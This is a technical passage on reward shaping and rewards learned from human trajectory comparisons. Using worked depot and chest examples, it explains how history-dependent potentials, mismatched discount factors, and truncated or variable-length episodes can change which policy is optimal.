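Forbes's group wanted to use exploration bonuses, which usually depend on the past. Their simplest method waits until the last step of the episode and then deducts all the bonuses the agent has received, with the appropriate discount. This method produces r′ from r and a bonus of 20 for visiting B. A more general version lets the designer choose when to deduct each bonus, as long as the deductions add up to the whole bonus and none comes before it. If the deduction comes one step after the bonus, the rewards via B become 20, −20 and 8. The potential is then 20 at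 B and 0 in the corridor, so it depends only on the state. r′ needs a potential that depends on the history because the routes merge before the bonus of 20 is deducted.

The paper proves that, under its conditions, this more general method produces exactly the potential-based rewards that preserve the optimal policies. Bahrpeyma adds a restriction on what "history" may include. If the potential depends on the learner's own changing estimates, the guarantee applies to a much larger process that contains the learner, not to the original environment.

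Equal returns are sufficient to keep the same policies optimal, but a particular task may not need them. For example, lowering the last reward via B from 8 to 5 changes that route's return to 5 and leaves A optimal. Ng and colleagues call the potential form necessary in the sense that, without further assumptions about the task, any other change except positive linear rescaling may make the agent choose a suboptimal policy. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that rewards outside this form can preserve the optimal policies of any non-trivial environment. These extra rewards are less of a concern for a learner that relies on noisy comparisons, because the answers rule many of them out. If the return via B were 5, people would prefer the route via A more than 99 times in 100 instead of 88.

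### Accurate returns with inaccurate rewards

Experiments by Early and colleagues give preliminary evidence on whether networks that learn from whole trajectories predict the returns correctly but the reward at each step incorrectly. Besides the key and charging tasks, they used a treasure zone that gives the agent a reward of −1 per step for the first 50 steps and +1 per step after that, a treasure zone that moves, and a simulated lunar lander that had to stay on its pad for 50 steps, take off again and hover. The networks saw only the returns during training, but the researchers had written the rewards themselves, so they could compare a network's step rewards with the true ones.

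They compared four networks. The first has no memory and adds up a reward for each state and action. The second is a recurrent network that predicts the return of the whole trajectory as a single number. To obtain step rewards from it, the researchers read off its prediction after every step and took the differences between successive readings. The third predicts a reward at every step and adds the rewards up, and the fourth does the same but also feeds the current state and action directly to its output layers. For the key task, the average squared errors over ten repeats, with their standard errors, were:

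| Network | Error in returns | Error in step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.764 ± 0.232 | 0.011 ± 0.000 |
| Recurrent, predicts the return | 0.360 ± 0.055 | 0.010 ± 0.008 |
| Recurrent, predicts step rewards | 0.488 ± 0.062 | 0.002 ± 0.000 |
| The same, with direct input | 0.391 ± 0.083 | 0.001 ± 0.000 |

The second network had the lowest error in returns, but its error in step rewards was ten times the fourth network's and hardly lower than that of the network without memory. The theory predicts this kind of mismatch. Training corrects only the second network's final output. Its earlier outputs are running totals for unfinished histories, which the returns do not determine. In principle, the returns constrain the step rewards of the third and fourth networks no more tightly. Those networks probably did better because a single function has to produce the reward at every step, which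 makes some ways of dividing the return easier to learn than others. Early's group suggests that the second network does poorly because training does not use its step rewards directly.

The tenfold gap on this one task is weak evidence by itself, since the standard error of 0.008 is nearly as large as the second network's average error. A few bad repeats could account for it. But the pattern also appeared in a preliminary test with a hidden switch, where the second network predicted returns better than the memoryless one but step rewards worse.

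A model's error in step rewards is a poor guide to its error in returns, and vice versa. If the model's reward is 0.1 too high at each of 100 steps, the average squared error per step is only 0.01, but the return is off by 10. If the errors instead alternate between +0.1 and −0.1, the average squared error is the same, but the return is exactly right.

In the lunar lander task, the second network again predicted returns best, yet agents trained on its rewards almost never learned to hover. Only agents trained on the fourth network's rewards reliably learned to do so, and they did better than agents trained on the true reward with the true hidden information. The researchers suggest that some errors in the learned reward may have made the task easier to learn. However, each agent also received the memory of the network that supplied its rewards, so the comparison cannot separate the effect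 of the rewards from that of the memory.

Numerical returns are more informative than people's choices between two trajectories, so comparisons would leave at least as much freedom.

### The same optimum at a different speed

An optimal policy is only useful if the agent finds it, and there the division of the return among the steps matters a great deal. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, shows why. It keeps an estimate of Q(h, a) for each action after each history. Whenever the agent takes a step, the algorithm updates the estimate for that step towards the reward plus the best estimate for the next step. Suppose that all estimates start at 0 and that each update replaces the old estimate completely. The estimates for the first step then develop as follows:

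| Times the agent has taken each route | r (A, B) | r′ (A, B) | All reward in the first step (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 20 | 10, 8 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 20 | 10, 8 |
| 3 | 10, 8 | 10, 8 | 10, 8 |

Each visit passes information about the last reward back by one step, so under r and r′ the estimates are correct only after three visits to each route. The last column uses the reward that gives 10 for stepping to A and 8 for stepping to B, which needs only one visit to each route.

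Suppose that the agent tries each route once and afterwards always takes the one with the higher estimate. Under r it goes via A, but under r′ it goes via B, because its estimate is 20 for B and 1 for A. After two more visits the estimate for B falls to 8, which is still higher than 1, so the agent never tries A again, even though A is the better route and the optimal policies under r and r′ are identical. The agent would have to explore deliberately to correct this mistake.

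Wiewiora (2003) described this effect precisely for ordinary potential-based shaping, as Bahrpeyma explains. A Q-learner that receives the extra reward and starts with estimates of 0 makes equivalent updates to one that receives no extra reward and starts with estimates equal to the potential. With histories as states, learning from r′ is therefore like learning from r with an initial estimate that 20 is still to come after B. The equivalence holds for learners that keep a table of estimates and choose actions by comparing them, but it isn't guaranteed for neural networks in general.

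RUDDER turns this into a method. It aims for a redistribution after which the expected future reward is always 0, so that each step's reward equals the change in expected return, as in the last column of the table. To approximate this, it trains a network to predict the final return from the sequence of states and actions, and uses the difference between successive predictions as the reward. The network resembles the second one in Early's experiments, except that it has to predict the final return at every step, so its intermediate predictions also have a target. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that with delayed rewards, temporal-difference methods, a common family of algorithms that includes Q-learning, need a number of updates that grows exponentially with the delay. They report that RUDDER is much faster on artificial tasks and improves scores on Atari games, especially those with delayed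 rewards. Bahrpeyma's review describes a similar technique for language models, in which Chan and colleagues (2024) spread the score for a complete response over its tokens.

An exploration bonus may not help if the return is divided poorly among the steps. Forbes and colleagues tested their 2024 methods in a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, with a reward only at the goal and at most 640 steps per episode. In the two settings with γ = 0.995, agents trained on the original reward alone did not learn the task and still took about 635 steps on average after ten million steps of training. With an exploration bonus that was deducted ten steps later, they took about 37 or 38 steps. But when the whole bonus was deducted at the end of the episode, without first subtracting its average, agents did as badly as those without a bonus. The measured spread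 came from parallel processes and different episodes, so it does not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

When γ is below 1, a deduction at the end also grows with the length of the episode. To cancel a bonus of 20 from 500 steps earlier at γ = 0.99, the last reward must include a deduction of 20 / 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 3,000. Forbes and colleagues had this problem in their 2025 experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with long episodes and very rare rewards. Agents with the end-of-episode deduction never scored a point, though the researchers ran each version only once. Deducting the bonus after a single step worked better, but over ten runs per version these agents still did significantly worse than agents that kept the whole bonus, even though keeping it can change which policy is optimal.

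## What happens when the discount factor changes?

In the depot task, r and r′ give the route via B the same return when γ = 1, because the 20 that r′ adds to the first step cancels the 20 it subtracts from the third. If an agent trains on r′ with a discount factor of 0.9, the added 20 still counts in full, but the deduction counts for only 0.81 × 20 = 16.2. The route via B therefore gains 3.8, which is enough to make it look better than the route via A.

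### How far a return moves

Let r and r′ be return-equivalent under γ, and let D be a trajectory's return under r′ minus its return under r, with a different discount factor γ′ in both. (If the returns under γ differ by a shared constant, subtract it from the first reward of r′. This moves every return equally, whatever the discount factor.) The step rewards differ by γΦ(hₜ₊₁) − Φ(hₜ), where Φ is the history potential, so

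D = Σ γ′ᵗ · (γΦ(hₜ₊₁) − Φ(hₜ)),

summed over the steps t = 0 to T − 1. The potential of each intermediate history hₜ appears twice, with the factor γ·γ′ᵗ⁻¹ in the step that leads to hₜ and with the factor −γ′ᵗ in the step that leaves it. The potentials at the start and the end are 0. Collecting terms gives

D = (γ − γ′) · Σ γ′ᵗ⁻¹Φ(hₜ),

where t now runs from 1 to T − 1. A trajectory's return therefore moves further the larger the potentials are and the longer they last. Via B the potential is 20 after the first step and 20 in the corridor, so at γ′ = 0.9 the formula gives 0.1 × (20 + 18) = 3.8, as before. Via A the potential is always 0 and the return is the same under both rewards.

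| γ′ | Via A, r and r′ | Via B, r | Via B, r′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 9.82 | 7.84 | 8.24 |
| 0.95 | 9.12 | 7.22 | 9.17 |
| 0.9 | 8.29 | 6.48 | 10.28 |

Under r, the route via A is better at every discount factor because it has the larger reward in both the first and the last step. The reversal under r′ comes entirely from how r′ divides the return. In other tasks, a lower discount factor can also change the optimal policy under the true reward, for instance when the choice is between a small early reward and a large late one. Excluding this separate effect requires comparing r and r′ at the same γ′.

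Under r′ the route via B wins when 20 − 12γ′² is greater than 1 + 9γ′², which means γ′² < 19/21, or γ′ below about 0.951. With an advance payment of K in place of 20, the condition becomes

K > (1 + γ′²) / (1 − γ′²).

At γ′ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 99.5, so an advance of K = 100 is enough to reverse the choice. At γ′ = 0.999, K must be about 1,000. Since comparisons of complete routes put no limit on K, for every γ′ below 1 there is a reward that fits all the answers perfectly but makes the agent choose the wrong route.

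Those amounts are large compared with a return of 10, but the depot task is very short. An advance of K, subtracted again n steps later, is worth K(1 − γ′ⁿ) to an agent trained with γ′ after fitting at γ = 1. If the corridor were long enough that the last reward came 100 steps after the first, then at γ′ = 0.99 the last reward would count for only 37 per cent of its undiscounted value, and an advance of 2.2 would reverse the choice.

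Raising the discount factor causes the opposite error, because γ − γ′ is then negative and the agent overrates routes with negative potentials. Suppose people's answers fit returns computed with γ = 0.9, under which r gives 6.48 via B. Rewards of −20, 0 and about 32.7 via B give the same return. If an agent trains on these rewards without a discount, its return is 12.7 via B and 10 via A, so it chooses B.

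The mismatch can also affect choices in the middle of an episode. Suppose B had a second exit that led straight to the depot for a reward of 9 under r. Under r′ the reward would be −11, because the deduction of 20 would fall on that step. At γ′ = 0.9, the expected returns from B are 9 for the exit and 7.2 for the corridor under r, but −11 and −10.8 under r′. An agent using r′ would therefore take the corridor, which delays the deduction by one step. At γ = 1 it would correctly take the exit.

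### When the change is harmless

If Φ depends only on the time step and all episodes have the same length, D is the same for every trajectory, so no choice changes. For example, adding 20 to the first step's reward and subtracting 20 from the third's on both routes would raise both returns by 3.8 at γ′ = 0.9, and A's return would still be 1.81 higher. The episodes need to have equal lengths because a shorter episode has fewer terms in the sum.

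The optimal policy also survives if it leads by enough. Let M be the largest absolute value of D on any complete trajectory. Let Δ be the lead of the best policy over the next-best under r with γ′. By the earlier argument about errors in a fitted reward, no policy's expected return moves by more than M, so the lead shrinks by at most 2M. The optimal policy therefore stays the same if

Δ > 2M.

"Next-best" here refers to policies that do not randomise. In a finite task, the return of a policy that randomises is an average of theirs, so it cannot beat all of them. If no potential is larger than Φ_max in absolute value and no episode is longer than T steps, summing the geometric series gives

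M ≤ |γ − γ′| · Φ_max · (1 − γ′ᵀ⁻¹) / (1 − γ′).

In the depot task at γ′ = 0.99, M is 0.398 and Δ is 1.98, so the route via A is guaranteed to stay optimal. The guarantee holds down to about γ′ = 0.975, but r′ doesn't reverse the choice until γ′ falls to 0.951. The bound is loose here because it allows for the two returns moving in opposite directions, and r′ moves only one of them. If r′ also subtracted 20 from the first reward via A and added it back to the third, the reversal would begin at 0.975. Replacing 2M with the difference between the largest and smallest values of D gives a sharper condition, which for r′ matches the actual reversal point of 0.951.

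Either condition is hard to use because Φ depends on the true reward, which nobody knows. A limit on the step rewards helps a little. If both rewards must lie between −10 and 10, one step can change the difference between their running totals by at most 20. At γ = 1 this difference must return to 0 by the end, so the potential cannot exceed 20 in a three-step task. In an episode of 1,000 steps it could reach 10,000, which would make the guarantee useless for most purposes.

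### Can a data source rule the problem out?

The reversal in the depot task is an instance of a general result. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) mainly studies learners that infer a reward from an agent's behaviour, but its theorems on changing the discount factor apply to any data source that potential shaping does not affect. For such a source, adding γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to a Markov reward never changes the data, whatever Φ is. Suppose also that the dynamics are non-trivial, meaning that in at least one state the choice of action affects the probabilities of the next state. Then for any other discount factor γ₂, some pair of rewards produces the same data but has different optimal policies under γ₂ (Theorem 54).

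The proof needs a potential at only one state. Skalse and Abate pick a state s that the agent can visit more or less often depending on its policy, and set Φ to X there and 0 everywhere else. They apply this shaping to the reward that is 0 everywhere, under which all policies tie. With γ₂, the expected return of a policy π becomes

X · (γ₁ − γ₂) · n(π) − pX,

where n(π) is the expected discounted number of arrivals at s and p is the probability of starting there. Apart from the constant pX, this is the formula for D with a potential at a single state. Policies that arrive at s more or less often no longer tie, so the set of optimal policies has changed.

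Theorem 55 is stronger, and uses a distance between rewards that is 0 when they rank all policies in the same order and a maximum of 1 when they rank them in reverse order. For any true reward, we can find two rewards that both fit the data and whose distance under γ₂ is as close to 1 as we like. This holds even if γ₁ and γ₂ are almost equal, because a large enough X makes the distortion outweigh the rest of the reward.

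Comparisons of complete trajectories do not meet the condition of these theorems as stated, because some potential shaping changes their results. The results stay the same only if the potential Φ is 0 at the end of an episode and has the same value at every start state. Whether the proof still works depends on where episodes can start.

With a single start state it nearly always does. The agent must have some influence over how often it visits at least two states, as Skalse and Abate show on the way to Theorem 55. If the task has only one terminal state, at least one of those two is not terminal, and the comparisons do not constrain its potential. This includes the start state, where a potential only adds a constant to all the returns. The exception is a task in which the agent's choices affect only which of several terminal states it ends in. In the depot task, a potential of 20 at B alone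 produces the rewards 20, −20 and 8. At γ′ = 0.9 their return is 8.48, just above the 8.29 via A. The deduction comes one step earlier than under r′, so the reversal occurs only when γ′ is below 0.909.

If every non-terminal state can be a start state, and people also compare trajectories that start in different states, a Markov potential must have the same value in every non-terminal state. D then depends only on episode length, so a new discount factor can change the optimal policy only if the agent can influence that length. But if people compare only trajectories with the same start state, the potentials at the start states can take any values, and the original proof holds.

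For history-dependent rewards, these exceptions mostly disappear. A history that already contains a step cannot be the start of an episode, so its potential can take any value until the episode ends. The dynamics need not be non-trivial in the sense of Theorem 54, as long as the agent has a choice of action at some step before the last. For example, if two buttons lead to the same next state, a Markov reward can't depend later on which button the agent pressed, but a history-dependent reward can add 20 for one button now and take the 20 back later. If the optimal policy under γ′ takes one action, a large enough potential of the right sign on the history that follows makes the other action better.

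These results show which reward functions can fit the data, not which ones a learner will typically find. The potential needed is roughly inversely proportional to the change in the discount factor, and a fitting method that favours small rewards may never produce an advance reward of 1,000. In long episodes with γ′ = 0.99, however, errors of ordinary size are enough to change the optimal policy, and the experiments by Early and colleagues suggest that networks can make such errors while predicting returns well.

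### Judges who do not discount exponentially

People may not weigh the future by powers of any γ. Studies in psychology and economics suggest that hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt), describes them better. The earlier derivation covers this case with small changes. If the fit used γ and the new weights are d(t), then

D = Σ (γ·d(t − 1) − d(t)) · Φ(hₜ).

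With k = 0.1, the weights for the depot task are 1, 0.909 and 0.833. The route via A is worth 8.5 under both rewards, while the route via B is worth 6.67 under r and 10 under r′. The choice therefore reverses here too, with A better under r and B better under r′.

Hyperbolic discounting can also change which plan an agent prefers as time passes. Skalse and Abate (2025) illustrate this with a gym example in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Buying a membership gives a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, while going home gives 0. With k = 1, the full plan is initially worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, which is better than going home. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home looks better. A resolute agent keeps to its original plan and exercises. A naïve agent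 makes a new plan at every step, so it buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees this and doesn't buy the membership. Only exponential discounting rules out such changes in preference in every task, a result Skalse and Abate credit to Strotz (1955) and Lattimore and Hutter (2014).

They then ask what a learner can infer from the behaviour of such agents, assuming Markov rewards, episodes of bounded length and agents that choose better actions more often without always choosing the best. Suppose the observed agent uses weights d₁ and the reward will be used with weights d₂. If the ratio d(1)/d(0) differs between them, then in every task where the agent has some control over which non-terminal states it reaches, each reward has a counterpart that produces the same observed behaviour but different behaviour under d₂ (Theorem 9). The ratio also matters in the formula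 for D, where the potential after the first step has no effect if d(1)/d(0) = γ. Hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 and exponential discounting with γ = 0.5 have the same ratio but different later weights. For such pairs, Theorem 8 still guarantees that the problem arises under some dynamics if the weights differ within the longest episode the state space allows.

History-dependent rewards fitted to complete trajectories avoid part of this difficulty. If the judge weighs the reward at step t by d(t), the undiscounted return of a learned reward d(t)·rₜ equals the judge's return. This reward depends on the time step, which a history records. In the gym, the learned rewards are −1, −8 and 10, and an agent that trains on them at γ = 1 buys the membership and exercises, like the resolute agent. The learner doesn't need to know how the judge discounts, as long as the fit and the training use the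 same discount factor. Markov rewards generally lack this protection. By Theorem 63 of the 2024 paper, under the same conditions as before, if the learner assumes the wrong discount factor for the observed agent, no discount factor for the new agent guarantees correct optimal policies.

The gym result can fail when the agent is trained with a different discount factor from the one used to fit the reward. At γ′ = 0.9, the rewards −1, −8 and 10 are worth −1 − 7.2 + 8.1 = −0.1, so the agent goes home at once. Clips from the middle of the episode would also cause a problem, because the same judge would prefer going home if asked at the gym door but prefers exercising when comparing complete trajectories. No reward with exponential discounting fits both answers.

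### Fitting without a discount and training with one

Knox and colleagues report that later papers by Ibarz, Lee, Ouyang and their co-authors follow Christiano's group in predicting people's answers to comparisons from undiscounted sums of reward. Knox and colleagues also observe that deep reinforcement learning needs discount factors artificially lower than the task's own. A reward fitted to comparisons without discounting may therefore be used by an algorithm that discounts it, and the reward model's accuracy on the comparisons does not reveal the mismatch.

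Their own experiments contain a small mismatch of this kind. They fitted rewards with γ = 1 for a delivery task on a grid, then computed policies with γ = 0.999. They used discounting because a poor policy can avoid the end of the episode forever, which makes its undiscounted return minus infinity and causes the calculation to fail. They chose 0.999 so that the effect on good policies, which finish quickly, would be negligible. This seems reasonable for their task, because the learned reward was a weighted sum of six features and had little flexibility to add reward early on one route and deduct a matching amount at the end. A recurrent network fitted to long trajectories has far more flexibility to shift reward in this way.

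Knox and colleagues suspect that learning works best if the fit and the policy both use the same discounting as the person who judged the clips. They call this guidance speculative and note that the subject lacks a rigorous treatment. They are also sceptical of hard-coding a discount factor below 1 in the fit, because people do not usually discount exponentially. For complete trajectories and history-dependent rewards, the important part of their advice is that the policy uses the same discounting as the fit, as the calculation in the gym example shows. If training requires γ′ = 0.99, the logistic formula can also use sums discounted with 0.99. Every reward that fits the answers then has the right returns, up to a constant, at the discount factor the agent uses.

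If the reward has already been fitted at γ, multiplying its value at step t by (γ/γ′)ᵗ has the same effect, since γ′ᵗ cancels in the return. For r′ at γ′ = 0.9, the rewards via B become 20, 0 and −14.8, and the return is still 8. However, late rewards become very large. With γ = 1 and γ′ = 0.99, the reward at step 500 is multiplied by about 150. The agent must then give the distant future as much weight as it would without a discount, which the lower discount factor was meant to avoid.

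The best-known application, language models, mostly avoids this problem. In the work that Knox and colleagues cite, each compared segment is a single step, a whole response. Its return is just its reward, so the discount factor has no effect on the predicted answers. If the agent's episode is also a single response treated as one step, it has no intermediate histories, so D is 0 for any γ′. If the episode is a conversation of several responses, the discount factor may affect which policy is optimal, but these comparisons don't determine it. If a designer spreads the score for a response over its tokens, each token becomes a step with its own potential, and a discount factor below 1 can again change which response is best.

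## What happens when episodes are cut short, extended or vary in length?

On the path via B, r′ takes back 20 in the last step. A lower discount factor shrinks this deduction. If the episode ends before that step, the agent keeps the whole 20.

### Episodes that end early

Suppose that something outside the agent's control ends every episode after H steps, before the agent can finish. The two returns then differ by the lead that r′ has at the cut, which the history potential Φ measures:

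G′(h_H) − G(h_H) = γᴴΦ(h_H).

In the depot task with γ = 1, the returns are:

| Episode ends after | Via A, r and r′ | Via B, r | Via B, r′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Step 2 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Step 3 | 10 | 8 | 8 |

An agent that trains on r′ in the shortened task goes to B and earns 0 under r, when it could have earned 1 by going to A. A much smaller advance would also mislead it, because any K above 1 is enough here. By contrast, lowering the discount factor to 0.99 reversed the choice only for K above 99.5.

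Discounting amounts to a cut at a random time. Suppose that after every step the episode ends with probability 1 − γ′. It then ends right after step t with probability γ′ᵗ⁻¹(1 − γ′), and for a reward fitted at γ = 1 the average difference between the two returns is

(1 − γ′) · Σ γ′ᵗ⁻¹Φ(hₜ),

which is the earlier formula for D. At γ′ = 0.9, one route via B in ten ends after the first step and 9 in 100 end after the second. With a lead of 20 in both cases, the average is 2 + 1.8 = 3.8, as before.

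A cut at step H changes no choice if all histories of length H have the same potential. The optimal policy for the shortened task also stays optimal under r′ if its return under r exceeds that of every other policy by more than the gap between the highest and lowest values of γᴴΦ(h_H). With a discount factor below 1, the effect of the potential fades as γᴴ gets smaller, provided the potential has a fixed upper limit. But if r′ adds 20 to the first reward and takes it back only at the end, the potential grows by a factor of 1/γ at every step, so the agent's return is too high by 20 wherever the cut falls.

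Comparisons of complete trajectories don't determine the value of a shortened episode, although stipulating that r is the true reward does. In the chest task, an agent that picks up the key and then runs out of time has a return of −1 under the chest reward and 9 under the key reward. Which return is right depends on whether the person values holding the key by itself, and they haven't been asked about that.

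Many episodes are cut short only for convenience in training, for instance when a simulation stops after a fixed number of steps although the real task goes on. Such a cut does no harm if the learning algorithm adds an accurate estimate of the best remaining return from the stopping point. The remaining return under r′ is lower by Φ(h_H), which cancels the lead. At B, for example, the total is 0 + 8 under r and 20 − 12 under r′, so both equal 8. If the algorithm instead treats the time limit as a real ending, it sets the remaining return to 0 and the lead stays in the total.

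Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the same problem for designers who add potential shaping on purpose. In his example, an agent in a state with a potential of 0 chooses between two final states. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the other gives 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the choices are worth 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent picks the worse one whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. The paper also describes a game in which two agents earn 10, 9 or −10 after two moves. If the state worth −10 is given a large enough potential, going there becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent gains by changing only its own choice.

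Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the extra reward on the last transition, but this fails because the states just before the end can also have different potentials. In the depot task, leaving it out would remove the deduction via B and let the agent keep the advance. His later remedy, setting the final potential to 0, also works when a trajectory stops at a time limit or at a planning program's search depth. A state where one trajectory stops can keep its usual potential in trajectories that pass through it. Designers can make this change because they wrote the potential. In a reward learned from comparisons, the potential is mixed with the rest of the reward, and subtracting it would require knowing the true reward.

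### Exits that the agent can choose

The error can cost more if the agent itself decides when to stop. Suppose that the agent may either end the episode after the first step or carry on to the depot:

| Plan | r | r′ |
|---|---|---|
| Go to A and stop | 1 | 1 |
| Go to A and carry on | 10 | 10 |
| Go to B and stop | 0 | 20 |
| Go to B and carry on | 8 | 8 |

Under r, the best plan is to take the full route via A. Under r′, the best plan is to go to B and stop, which is worth 0 under r. An agent that optimizes r′ therefore loses 10, compared with 1 when the episode was cut short by something outside the agent's control.

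But a free exit can be less dangerous than a forced stop. It leaves the full route via A available at its correct return of 10, so the agent chooses to stop at B only if the advance there exceeds 10. With an advance of 5, a forced stop after one step would mislead the agent but a free exit would not.

The effect of negative potentials also depends on whether the agent is forced to stop or can choose to. If the rewards via A were −19, 0 and 29, a forced stop after one step would make A look worse than B. With a free exit, the agent could continue to the depot and collect the full 10, so an underrated history causes a problem only if stopping there is the best plan.

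Free exits are riskier in larger tasks because there are more places to stop. The earlier case of four actions at each of ten steps had 349,524 unfinished histories. An agent that can stop anywhere compares the running totals of all of them with the returns of the complete trajectories. A single history with a large enough potential can lead it to stop there, even if the potentials are small nearly everywhere else. With a forced cut at step H, only the potentials of histories of that length matter.

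### A constant added to every step

Adding the same constant to every reward can change the optimal policy if the agent can end the episode early. Adding −5 to every reward in r makes the rewards via A −4, −5 and 4, for a return of −5, and those via B −5, −5 and 3, for a return of −7. The gap is still 2, so the new reward fits people's answers as well as r does. But if the agent may stop before the first step for a return of 0, stopping is optimal under the new reward, while under r it is optimal to continue via A for a return of 10.

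Adding a constant c to the reward at every step raises the return after n steps by c·n when γ = 1. If every episode has the same length T, every complete trajectory's return rises by c·T, so comparisons between them don't change. If episode lengths can differ, the added amount depends on the length, and the agent can gain or lose return by changing it.

Knox and colleagues used this fact to prove that equal-length comparisons do not always identify the reward. If both clips in a pair have n steps, the constant adds c·n to both sums. The logistic formula then predicts the same answers with or without the constant, so even unlimited data cannot distinguish the two rewards. But their optimal policies can differ in a variable-horizon task, where trajectories of different lengths are possible from at least one state. In the paper's example, an agent in a grid world receives −1 per step until it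 reaches a goal. If the constant changes this to +1, every optimal policy avoids the goal.

The proof depends on the trajectories having equal lengths. In the chest task, the direct route takes three steps and the detour five. An offset of −5 per step would increase the gap between their returns from 2 to 12. The model would then predict that people almost never choose the detour, but they choose it about 12 times in 100. Comparisons of complete trajectories can therefore determine the constant if the trajectories vary in length, whereas the usual data sets of equal-length clips cannot.

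As a stopgap, Knox and colleagues propose adding clips in which the episode ends before the clip does. They fill the remaining steps with an absorbing state, an artificial state that the agent enters at the end of the episode and never leaves, and fix its reward at 0. Suppose one three-step clip shows a keyless agent walking, trying the chest and then spending a step in the absorbing state, for a sum of −1. Another shows three steps of walking, for a sum of −3. People prefer the first about 88 times in 100. An offset of −5 on the real steps only would change the sums to −11 and −18 and raise the prediction above 99.9 per cent, so the offset can now be inferred from people's answers.

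In tests on 100 randomly generated grid tasks, the model that sums rewards did worse without such clips. With human answers, it did much worse. The group's own model, which scores clips by how far their decisions are from the best available ones, seemed unaffected in both cases.

The stopgap assumes that people give no value to the time after an episode ends. Knox and colleagues doubt that this is always true, because an agent that finishes early may be free to do something else useful. They add that other groups remove the ambiguity by normalising the learned rewards, limiting their range or penalising large parameters, without discussing what this assumes about the true reward. The assumption can change which policy is optimal. If the true returns in the depot task were −10 via A and −8 via B, an agent that could end the episode without penalty should do so at once. Normalising the step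 rewards to a mean of 0 would add 3 to each step and change the returns to −1 and 1, so the agent would take the route via B.

Many researchers make all training episodes the same length. This is safe as long as episode length stays fixed, but a constant added to the reward at each step can affect which policy is optimal if someone reuses that reward in a task where episodes can end early.

### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

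The same constant has caused trouble in imitation learning, where an agent learns from recordings of an expert. A common method trains a network called a discriminator to estimate the probability D that a step came from the expert, and rewards the agent for steps with a high D. The reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, so an agent that reaches the goal in 10 steps with D = 0.9 earns about 23, while one that wanders for 100 steps with D = 0.5 earns about 69. The reward log D is always negative, so the agent may do best by ending the episode quickly, even by failing.

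*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these effects survival bias and termination bias, and recommends reward functions that can be either positive or negative. A reward learned from comparisons usually can be, but when the clips are of equal length, the answers to the comparisons don't determine its sign.

Such a bias can also make a method look better than it is. *DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small diagnostic tasks, includes a pair designed to expose this. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in the first task and −1 in the second. A method biased towards ending episodes does well in the second task because of its bias, but fails in the first. *DERAIL* attributes the bias to the many implementations that set the value of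 final states to 0 instead of learning it.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) instead learns a reward for the absorbing state, written r(s_a), from what happens after the expert's and the agent's episodes end. The return from the last real step is then

r(s_T, a_T) + γ·r(s_a) + γ²·r(s_a) + …

With this change, adding a constant to every reward, including those after the end, is harmless. At γ = 0.9, an offset of −5 on every step adds up to −5 / (1 − 0.9) = −50 for every trajectory, whether it stops at once or after three steps. Knox's stopgap determines the constant by fixing the value of the absorbing state, whereas this method leaves the constant undetermined but makes it affect all trajectories equally. If applied to comparisons, this method would also avoid assuming that time after the end is worth nothing, provided people see and judge that time.

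The method has practical drawbacks. The infinite sum can be replaced by the closed form γ·r(s_a)/(1 − γ), but *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* reports that this was much less stable in training. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that the method turns a task of limited length into an infinite one and requires changes to the environment's software. Without discounting (γ = 1), the offset would add up without limit, so the calculation needs a fixed total length, with absorbing steps filling the rest of each episode.

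### Episodes longer than the data

Extending an episode causes a different problem. Suppose the agent can now continue from the depot to one of two further rooms. The comparisons fix the sum of the rewards for the first three steps, and both r and r′ give the right sum because the potential at the depot is 0. But none of the returns that people compared included a fourth step, so the comparisons don't constrain its reward. A reward that fits every answer can give 1,000 for one room and −1,000 for the other.

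In practice, a neural network still produces a number for the fourth step, which depends on how the network generalises. A network that reads the history must also handle an input longer than any in its training data. Kim and colleagues trained the *Preference Transformer* on three-second clips of 100 steps. It avoids longer inputs by reading only the most recent 100 steps when it supplies rewards to an agent.

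An input of the last 100 steps is enough when the relevant past is recent. Kim's group used the network to train a simulated one-legged robot to do double backflips, which require a reward that depends on how many times the robot has turned within a jump. An agent failed to learn this when its learned reward depended only on the current state and action. The 100-step limit would be a serious problem in a large version of the chest task. If the agent picked up the key 150 steps before reaching the chest, and nothing in the last 100 steps showed whether it had the key, the network could not distinguish it from an agent without the key.

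Training and use also differ in which positions the rewards come from. During training, the network produces a reward at each of the 100 positions in a clip, and the comparisons constrain only a weighted sum of these rewards. During use, the agent receives the reward from the last position of the window. In a 1,000-step episode, about 900 of the rewards therefore come from a position that supplied one reward in 100 during training. A network could give 0 at the last position, spread the clip's score over the other 99, and still predict people's answers almost as well, but an agent trained on it would receive almost no guidance.

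The experiments suggest that the network did not learn such an extreme solution. In the example that Kim and colleagues plot, the learned reward rises as a simulated ant approaches its goal and falls when the ant flips over. The high maze scores reported earlier are also evidence against an extreme solution. The comparisons did not guarantee this result, so it must be partly due to the network's design and training.

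A recurrent network has no fixed window, but if it was trained on clips of 100 steps, its hidden state after 1,000 steps may take values that never occurred in training. In a task like Early's charging zone, where the treasure's value depends on the time already spent charging, a network trained on at most 100 steps of charging has no data to show whether the value keeps growing after that.

### Unfinished text

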